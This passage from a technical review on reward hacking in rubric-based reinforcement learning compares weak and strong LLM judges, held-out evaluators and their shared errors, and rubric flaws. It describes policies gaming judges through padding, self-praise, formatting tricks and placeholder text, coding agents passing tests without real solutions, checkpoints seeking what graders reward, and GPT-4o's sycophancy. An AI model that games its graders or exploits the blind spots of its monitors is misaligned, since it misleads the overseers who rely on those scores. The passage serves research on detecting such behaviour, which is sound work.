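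Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Training step | Panel's score, weak-judge run | HealthBench, weak-judge run | HealthBench, strong-judge run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

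The weak-judge policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell by 0.015, about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a 25% loss, but its own figures give 19%.) This fall is weak evidence by itself because each setting had only one training run. The strong-judge policy's lead grew from 0.012 at step 100 to 0.039 at step 450, which is more convincing.

It is less clear that the panel is stronger than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on passes and on failures and is 100 for a perfect judge. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. So when the panel rejects a credit from GPT-OSS-120B, the panel may be wrong. The comparison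 used responses from GPT-4 models, so it does not show how accurate the panel is on responses from late in training.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

The panel has to give three expensive verdicts on every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated the average log-probability per token of each response twice, once with the rubric in view and once without it. The gap is the average difference:

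$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

If a response has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.1 without it, its gap is −0.3. The rubric makes a typical token $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35, times as probable. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it.

This works only if the policy writes good responses when it can see the rubric, which it did from the start. Throughout the weak-judge runs, the panel scored those responses between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Without the rubric, the policy never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. The gap therefore measures the distance to a good, nearly fixed target, and learning phrases that GPT-4o-mini overrates does not bring the policy closer.

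In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that rise together for the first 200 steps will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is a harder test. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint.

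In the medical runs with the weak judge, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 points (out of 100) below the best checkpoint on the panel's score, at all three policy sizes. The checkpoint chosen by the training judge's score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. Stopping too late therefore lowered the score only modestly, and the gap's main benefit would have been to save a few hundred steps of useless training.

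Responses in medicine became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing under the weak judge, so longer responses do not explain the result. But the measure depends on the rubric and on a starting model that can follow it, because a model that writes poor responses even when shown the criteria would provide a poor target.

### Two judges every 20 steps

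Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel on test questions from the same datasets as the training questions. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two judges on benchmarks whose prompts and criteria were not in the training data. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered the 1,000 HealthBench-Hard prompts or a set of ResearchQA questions. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the answers.

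In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold score fell further in the science run, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600, while the reward on the training prompts was close to its maximum.

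At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini passed 87.7% of the desirable criteria and Sonnet passed 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini passed and Sonnet rejected 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. On science, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. If Sonnet is right, almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were optimistic, and optimistic errors did the most harm per unit of misranking in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment.

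Yang and colleagues' remedy is to remove a random subset of criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt face the same subset, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is absent. The table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy size | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
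|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline. Peak scores barely changed, and in the largest science run the gold score still fell by 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. In the medical run, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a lower score than dropping none.

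The medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical setting twice with half the criteria dropped. The first run averaged 26.2, the score in the table, but the second averaged 23.1, slightly below the score with the full rubric. These two runs used the same settings but differed by more than any medical gain in the table. The seven-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance, although it too comes from one run per setting.

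The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single call, so a team could log the scores on the dropped criteria and treat them as held-out evaluators. That would be a mistake. A criterion that is absent at one step can return the next time the policy sees the prompt. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so they still count for other prompts at the same step. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage with a fraction $f$ of the criteria dropped is

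$$E[u_{\text{dropped}}] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}$$

where $u_{\text{full}}$ is the advantage under the full rubric. On average, training therefore pushes in the same direction as before, and every criterion contributes.

Random dropout leaves some criteria out of the reward for the whole run. If the policy sees each prompt twice and half the criteria drop out each time, about a quarter of the criteria specific to that prompt never count. But the training judge still grades them, so their scores contain its errors, including those the policy has learned to exploit on other criteria. A held-out criterion therefore needs a different judge. It and its near-duplicates also need to stay out of the reward for the entire run. Duplicates are common enough that Yang and colleagues also tested dropping similarly worded criteria together. If two criteria express the same requirement and each drops out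 independently half the time, both are absent only 25% of the time.

### Can a biased judge produce the divergence?

Yang and colleagues argue that their divergence cannot come from a fixed bias in either judge. If GPT-4o-mini always scored 30 points too high and Sonnet always scored 5 points too low, both curves would still follow true quality, so one could not rise while the other fell. This is true of a constant bias, but a judge can be consistently wrong in other ways.

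One possibility is a judge with fixed error rates. If it passes a share $a$ of the criteria that a response fails to meet, and rejects a share $b$ of those that it meets, then a true pass rate of $q$ appears as

$$a + (1-a-b)\,q$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0$, when the true rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the measured rate falls from 0.70 to 0.58. The judge's overstatement grows from 0.20 to 0.28 even though the policy has not exploited anything. Fixed error rates can therefore widen the gap between the proxy and gold curves, but they cannot make the curves move in opposite directions unless one judge is worse than chance, so opposite movement is stronger evidence of exploitation than a growing gap.

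The gold judge's error is more troublesome when it follows a fixed rule that depends on the response. Suppose true quality rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the training judge measures it perfectly. The gold judge wrongly deducts 0.05 for every extra 100 words, and the answers grow by 300 words. The gold score falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while the proxy score rises to 0.60. These scores look exactly like overoptimization, but the gold judge's length penalty caused the drop. Responses do lengthen in such runs. In Yang and colleagues' science run with the full rubric, every late response reached the length limit.

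Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also examined the responses. Responses from late in the run with the full rubric were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which fits a real decline. But they did not have people rate the responses, so it remains uncertain how much of the 21.5-point fall is real.

The gold judge can also fall for the same tricks as the training judge, in which case comparing the two would give no warning. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B can, with enough training, find patterns that fool much stronger judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. In the same study, when the training judge reasoned before giving a verdict, the resulting policies scored higher with the gold judge if the training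 judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. A training judge that learns this way probably also picks up some of the gold judge's errors, which would make the gold score less independent.

### Judges with known flaws

Deliberately adding a flaw to the reward makes it possible to track exploitation directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL on this idea. An ordinary judge gives a clean score, and a second judge checks for one irrelevant feature. The reward is

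$$r = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not. The features were particular words, a rigid format, a warm closing phrase and praise of the response itself. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each feature on two tasks, instruction following and HealthBench. The reward minus the clean score is exactly the bonus, so an average gap of 0.10 means that 20% of the responses have the feature.

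In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the clean score fell or leveled off. Exploitation became established between steps 68 and 478. It began early for features that appeared about as often in good responses as in bad ones, or slightly more often, and late for self-praise, which was more common in bad ones. A likely reason is that training reinforces everything that good responses contain, including irrelevant features. In the other two runs, the policy did not exploit the feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature was too rare in that task for the policy to discover in time. A judge may therefore have exploitable flaws even if a few hundred steps pass without divergence.

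The clean score does not have the injected flaw, but it is not held out because it is part of the reward. As with any optimized head, a drop in it is therefore more informative than a rise. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 checkpoints. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average does not show whether the judge's scoring became more lenient late in training.

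Wang and colleagues also tested the final models on a benchmark close to each training task (IFBench for instruction following) and on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers:

| Reward used in training | IFBench, after instruction training | Arena-Hard, after instruction training | HealthBench, after medical training | Arena-Hard, after medical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
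| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 | No exploitation | No exploitation |
| Bonus for tone | No exploitation | No exploitation | 43.2 | 10.7 |

The self-praising model lost eight points on IFBench, but its Arena-Hard score was slightly higher than the starting model's. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same tricks. The damage may also have been confined to the training task, or Arena-Hard, on which all these models score around 10, may be too hard to separate them. A steady score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that training has done no harm.

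The HealthBench scores also show why a comparison run is useful. Training on the clean score alone raised the HealthBench score by 4.6 points, while the models that learned to exploit the word and tone bonuses gained only 1.6 and 0.4 points. Both still scored above the starting model, so someone who only compared scores before and after training would have judged both runs successful.

CHERRL can also test ways of detecting exploitation without a gold judge. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent search the training logs, which contained the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards but not the clean scores. The best version of the agent located the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five runs and 82 steps in the sixth, where the format spread gradually. Since all six runs contained exploitation, the test does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The injected features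 are also visible in the text, which makes them easier to find than flaws such as subtle factual errors.

### The case for a cheap judge

Plesner and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about cheap judges. They screened 52 models as judges, selected 12 and trained Qwen3 policies against them on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the trained policies, and the researchers averaged the three scores. On the hard HealthBench prompts, these were some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy, which started at 0.16:

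| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judges (F1) | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |

(F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of correct passes that it finds. A perfect judge scores 1.)

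Across all of Plesner and colleagues' tests of this policy, Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best judge on average and captured 95% of the available improvement, at about 1% of the gold judges' cost. They chose it after seeing the results, so it may do less well on a new task. The simpler rule of taking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy captured 82% of the improvement on average, but only 46% on the full HealthBench mix.

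Training length probably explains much of the disagreement with the other studies. Plesner and colleagues stopped after 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench, and their HealthBench runs generated 96,000 responses. Dataset sizes and the number of passes through them suggest that the gold score peaked after roughly 200,000 responses in Yang and colleagues' science run, and that the HealthBench score peaked after roughly 420,000 in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge run. The comparison is imperfect because Plesner and colleagues used a higher learning rate and no KL penalty, so their policies may have moved further with each response.

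Mahmoud and colleagues' results support this explanation. At step 100, their weak-judge policy had gained 78% as much on HealthBench as the strong-judge policy and was still improving. By step 450, that share had fallen to 62%. Researchers who stopped at step 100 could reasonably have concluded that the weak judge was adequate.

GPT-4o-mini would cost about $0.87 per 1,000 responses at the token counts that Plesner and colleagues measured for Gemma 4 26B, nearly twice as much as Gemma. It also tends to err by passing criteria it should reject. In Mahmoud and colleagues' science data, it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, whereas Gemma's errors on HealthBench were more evenly balanced. This balance may matter, but the evidence from Plesner and colleagues is weak. In their runs with the 8-billion-parameter policy, a judge's rate of false passes predicted the final score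 better than its rate of false rejections did, but neither predicted it well.

The claim that a cheap judge is good enough is also limited in scope. Plesner and colleagues compared the cheap judges with one another and with a few expensive ones, but they did not train a policy against any of the three gold judges, which may have produced a higher score than the best they observed. They report gold scores only for the end of each run, so readers cannot tell whether quality was still rising or had begun to fall. They also did not test for reward hacking, and some of their results are reason for caution. On PRBench, average response length grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end between 35% and 96% of responses were cut off.

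The size of the loss also depends on the gold judge. On the mixed test sets, choosing the cheapest accurate judge led to a loss of 0.050 when Claude graded the policies, 0.021 when Gemini did and 0.019 when GPT-5.5 did. All three judges gave the same verdict on 81.5% of criteria in a HealthBench sample. Two experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

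Developers need a stronger judge for evaluation even if a weaker one is good enough for training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B each had an F1 of 0.76 against the gold judges on the fixed sample, but training against Gemma doubled the policy's score, while training against Qwen halved it.

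## Errors that the reward and the evaluator share

A held-out evaluator reveals only the errors it does not share with the training scorer, even if it is a much stronger judge. In the earlier calculation, it revealed a fraction $1-r$ of the inflation, where $r$ is the correlation between the two scorers' errors. That correlation depends on what the scorers share, which may be a backbone, training labels, a base model, a developer or written criteria, and removing one of these leaves the others in place.

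### Another head on the same backbone

The easiest held-out evaluator to build is a reward head that the developers leave out of the reward. For example, a team could train a policy on ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness heads and monitor the honesty head. But all 19 heads share one hidden state, so if a true answer and a fluent false one produce the same state, every head scores them equally. No head's score will therefore fall when the policy makes a mistake that the backbone does not represent.

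The heads can also rise together for no good reason. A linear head multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights, so if training shifts the average hidden state by $\delta$, the scores of a trained head and an unseen head change by

$$\Delta s_{\text{trained}} = w_{\text{trained}}\cdot\delta, \qquad \Delta s_{\text{unseen}} = w_{\text{unseen}}\cdot\delta$$

If the two heads' weight vectors have equal length and the policy moves in the direction that raises the trained head fastest, the unseen head rises by the trained head's increase multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) computed directions in ArmoRM's hidden states for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and the cosines between them ranged from 0.341 to 0.954. If the heads' weights had similar angles, an unseen head would rise 34% to 95% as much as the trained one without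 any change in its own attribute. This estimate is rough because Nadaf apparently derived the directions from pairs of responses, not from the heads' weights.

Another reason to expect overlap is that Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM from a reward model that had already learned a single overall preference from comparisons, rather than from an ordinary language model. Its frozen features may therefore be biased toward whatever distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones in that earlier data.

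Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, analyzed a reward model with two kinds of heads on one backbone. One head learned an overall score from comparisons, and the others learned ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. Let $s$ be a response's overall score and $m$ the average of its attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the training data, there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that every response satisfies

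$$m \ge c\,s - \varepsilon$$

This inequality is a drawback for monitoring, though they present it as a safeguard because a policy that raises the overall score also raises the lower bound on the attribute average. The inequality applies to the heads' scores, not the attributes themselves, so it also holds for responses that exploit the reward. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a nonsense response with an overall score of 6 still gets an attribute average of at least 2.

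The theorem may have little force in practice. It assumes that hidden states have a limited size, which already limits every head's score, so the inequality holds for any two linear heads if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, and the result matters only if $\varepsilon$ is small. It also concerns the average, so one attribute's score can still fall. The experiments provide better evidence. Using the overall head alone as the reward led to about the same gold scores as averaging it with the attribute heads, as one would expect if the heads carried much the same information.

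Reward heads not used in training can still reveal problems. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences computed from ArmoRM's correctness and helpfulness ratings. They scored responses to 128 test prompts on those two ratings and on three unseen objectives: honesty, coherence and one labeled "ArmoRM", apparently the reward model's overall score. Policies from standard training methods did noticeably worse on the unseen objectives, while policies from methods designed to withstand a change in preferences did better.

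A fall in an unseen head's score is stronger evidence than a rise, because shared features tend to raise all the heads' scores together. A rise could have causes other than real improvement. Sahu and Wells used the ratings from before ArmoRM's verbosity correction, so longer answers alone could have raised both the trained and unseen objectives. If the "ArmoRM" objective is the overall score, it also includes the two trained ratings.

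### The same labels or the same base model

A separate reward model avoids the shared backbone, but developers often train it on the same preference labels. If the labelers tended to prefer long answers, both models will learn to score them higher. Dividing the labels between the two models helps with random mistakes, which differ from one part to the other, but not with the labelers' habits, which appear in both.

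*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test of this approach, in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, optimized a policy against one and measured it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from the starting model. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap may have understated how much the policy exploited its reward model, because the two reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

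Much of the early evidence on shared errors comes from ensembles, groups of reward models whose scores developers combine into one reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same base model on the same data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the head's initial weights and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

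Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold score. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the gold score did not fall when the reward was the lowest score in the ensemble or included a penalty for disagreement among its models. This held even after they flipped 25% of the labels at random, although the plain average then led to overoptimization. With PPO, the first two rewards also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. Models that differed only in their seed therefore made different enough errors for combining them to help.

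However, the experiment could not reveal errors that come from the labels. The gold model had produced the labels, so anything it scored highly counted as correct, and the flipped labels followed no pattern that a reward model could learn. Real labels contain systematic preferences that every member of an ensemble can learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks, two of which used human preference labels. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and rescored the winners with the others. Models that shared the first one's pretraining seed gave the winners higher scores than models with a different pretraining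 seed did.

A policy can earn high reward with responses that the reward model's base model represents badly, and an evaluator built on the same base model will tend to overrate them too. In one experiment, the base models differed only in pretraining seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. These base models were very similar, yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time on two of the tasks.

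Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that varied only the later training. Both beat single reward models, but neither eliminated exploitation. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. The ensemble members still shared their labels, architecture and source of pretraining text, and the experiment does not show which of these caused the remaining exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues recognized that their main evaluator, a larger T5 model trained on the same data as the reward models, might also share their errors, so they added a second evaluator, Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data.

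### Judges from different companies

A panel of language-model judges from several companies avoids an obvious common backbone or set of labels. The judges may still make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\bar r$, the variance of their average error is $(1+(k-1)\bar r)/k$ times that of a single judge. Setting this equal to $1/k_{\text{eff}}$ gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

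$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

As the number of judges $k$ grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches $1/\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between judges. With an average correlation of 0.4, any number of judges is therefore equivalent to at most 2.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human labels counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Asking the judges to reason before answering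 raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But on RewardBench, where the labels are more clear-cut, the nine judges were still worth only 2.0 independent judges. The best judge there was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%, so labeling some data to find the best judge may be a better use of money than paying for more judges. Kohli also estimates that human panels are about twice as independent, but that figure may be too high because he drew each human label at random from all the labels for an item, which hides the consistent habits of individual people.

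Choosing judges from different developers seems to help less than one might expect:

| Study | Error correlation, same developer | Error correlation, different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

*SynthAVE* (2026), which tests judges of automatically generated product labels, found the largest difference, but its 21 judges still provided only as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Some of the judges may have differed only in their prompts, which would explain the high correlation within a model family.

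The frontier figures come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. On RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth 1.4. Correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. That seems to recommend small judges as independent monitors, but the correlation alone is misleading when the judges differ in accuracy. If a training judge has error rate $p_T$, an evaluator has error rate $p_E$ and their errors have correlation $r$, the share of the training judge's errors that the evaluator repeats is

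$$P(E \text{ wrong} \mid T \text{ wrong}) = p_E + r\sqrt{\frac{p_E(1-p_E)(1-p_T)}{p_T}}$$

The six frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong 11% of the time on average, and the five open-weight ones 34%. Putting these averages into the formula gives:

| Training judge | Evaluator | Error correlation | Errors that the evaluator repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Frontier | 0.07 | 14% |
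| Frontier | Open-weight | 0.07 | 43% |
| Frontier | Frontier, different developer | 0.42 | 48% |

A frontier judge would catch most of a small judge's errors, which supports the usual practice of training with a small judge and evaluating with a strong one. If the training judge is a frontier model, a second frontier judge misses about half of its errors. An open-weight judge catches barely more of them, and it would also disagree with about a third of the training judge's correct verdicts.

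The figures depend on the attribute. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, the frontier judges were wrong 32% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.41. By the same formula, one frontier judge would repeat about 60% of another's errors. All these estimates are for fixed benchmark responses. Results could be worse for a trained policy than on the benchmark, because the policy can produce more of the kinds of response that most judges overrate.

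Shared errors also distort significance tests, because ten judges voting on 100 pairs of responses give fewer than 1,000 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from a part of RewardBench where this matters most. In 28% of the samples, treating all the votes as independent gave a significant difference, but counting each pair once did not. The problem almost disappeared on mathematics. A team that compares two checkpoints with a panel should therefore treat each prompt as one observation, however many judges vote on it.

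### The same written criteria

Changing the judge does not fix errors in the criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine each require the answer to mention a particular fact, and the tenth requires that it contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer that mentions four of the facts scores 5/10. A long answer that mentions eight of them and adds three false claims scores 8/10. A perfect judge would give these same scores, so an evaluator with the same rubric would not reveal the problem.

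Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in their medical run with the strong training judge. They had a panel of three frontier models compare the trained policy's responses with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. The same three models made both comparisons, so the reversal comes from the rubric, not the choice of judge.

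The panel also rated the responses on a seven-point scale without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. This is probably because criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share for the second group fell slightly.

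The ratings without a rubric could also be wrong, since judges may dislike long answers that a doctor would find thorough. But Mahmoud and colleagues also counted factual claims, and the number of incorrect ones grew during training. This is consistent with a real loss of quality, although longer answers would contain more errors even at a constant error rate. A stronger training judge reduced the loss in overall quality. In separate comparisons, the loss in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it was 1.65 and 0.31.

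This result also weakens the earlier evidence from HealthBench, because 76.1% of the weight in its criteria likewise rewards responses for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues found that HealthBench's rubrics also favored the trained policy, while judges without the rubrics favored the starting model. Criteria from a different source can therefore have the same gap. A team with a panel of judges can check for this gap by removing the rubric from the judges' instructions and asking them which of two responses is better.

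Judges can also make similar mistakes when they apply a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 incorrect credits into three types:

| Type of error | Invented example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | The criterion asks for a drug and its dose, and the answer names only the drug | 36.0% |
| Treating something unstated as stated | The answer never gives the required warning, but the judge infers it | 34.6% |
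| Accepting a loose match | The criterion asks for a specific side effect, and the answer discusses side effects in general | 29.4% |

The proportions were nearly the same for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, although the weaker judge made far more errors. A stronger evaluator may therefore be fooled by the same tricks as the training judge, only less often. The panel may be fooled too, but the table could not show this because it omits credits that the panel also wrongly accepted.

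Tests that developers hide from a coding agent have a similar limitation. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents programming problems with some tests visible and others from the same suites hidden. Some programs passed every test without solving the problem in general, because the suites did not cover enough cases. A few honest solutions failed a hidden test. Language models that read the code were better than the hidden tests at distinguishing exploits from honest solutions, but the comparison rests on few confirmed exploits, and people reviewed mainly the programs that an automatic check had flagged.

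Besides learning the flaws of one scorer, a policy may learn the more general habit of working out what graders reward and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behavior. Later checkpoints tended to do what the documents said the grader rewards more often, even when users or developers wanted something else, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks.

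Such a policy could score well with any evaluator whose preferences it can predict, even one that never contributed to its reward. A high held-out score would then not distinguish a policy that is reliably honest from one that is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty. Adding more evaluators with predictable preferences would not help. Højmark and colleagues' method can distinguish the two kinds of policy because it changes what the model believes about the grader.

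### Measuring independence

The labeled responses that a team uses to check an evaluator's accuracy can also show how many errors it shares with the training judge, provided that the team picks them at random and not for disagreement between the scorers. With invented figures, the results for one attribute might be:

| | Starting model | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with trusted labels | 400 | 400 |
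| Training judge wrongly passes | 40 | 100 |
| Evaluator wrongly passes the same responses | 12 | 55 |
| Share of false passes that the evaluator misses | 30% | 55% |

The evaluator looked fairly independent at the start but missed more than half of the false passes later. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points for the early figure and about 10 for the late one. The share of false passes that the evaluator misses is more useful for monitoring than the overall error correlation, which also counts false failures and depends on how accurate each scorer is. The correlation is still worth computing for a panel. Kohli's estimates became stable with about 200 labeled items.

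Kohli recommends caution when $k_{\text{eff}}$ is less than half of $k$. This rule cannot detect a problem when the reward head is compared with only one evaluator. For two scorers, $k_{\text{eff}}/k$ equals $1/(1+\bar r)$, which never falls below one half. It equals one half when their errors are identical, so even a reward head and a perfect copy of it would pass.

Teams can track disagreement between the reward head and the evaluator without labels, and should do so separately for each attribute. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt at regular intervals during training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. Some loss of agreement is therefore normal when a policy optimizes against one scorer and the other has different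 errors.

Suppose scores from the harmlessness and correctness heads have both risen by one standard deviation. The rank correlation between head and evaluator has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3 for harmlessness but stayed at 0.6 for correctness. The harmlessness problem is already visible in the correlation, but an error shared by the correctness head and evaluator would not be. A team that can afford more labels for only one attribute would therefore add them for correctness.

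The average correlation among several evaluators can hide which of them fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority vote became less reliable. If three of five judges pass the same padded answers, the majority vote passes them too, however independent the other two judges are.

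## Human spot checks

A person who reads a sample of the policy's responses can notice a fault that no scorer measures. For example, a reader can see that every answer now opens with a compliment. A correctness score doesn't measure flattery, and a panel with a rubric grades only the rubric's criteria.

People's mistakes also differ in part from a model's. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters and an AI system at Google DeepMind checked the facts in 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the average rater on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and the raters' majority vote on 71.3%. Using the vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences,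 so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

Raters checked between 13 and 25 sentences an hour in different rounds of the study, so one person would need 6 to 12 hours to check 150 sentences. A whole response can contain dozens of sentences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

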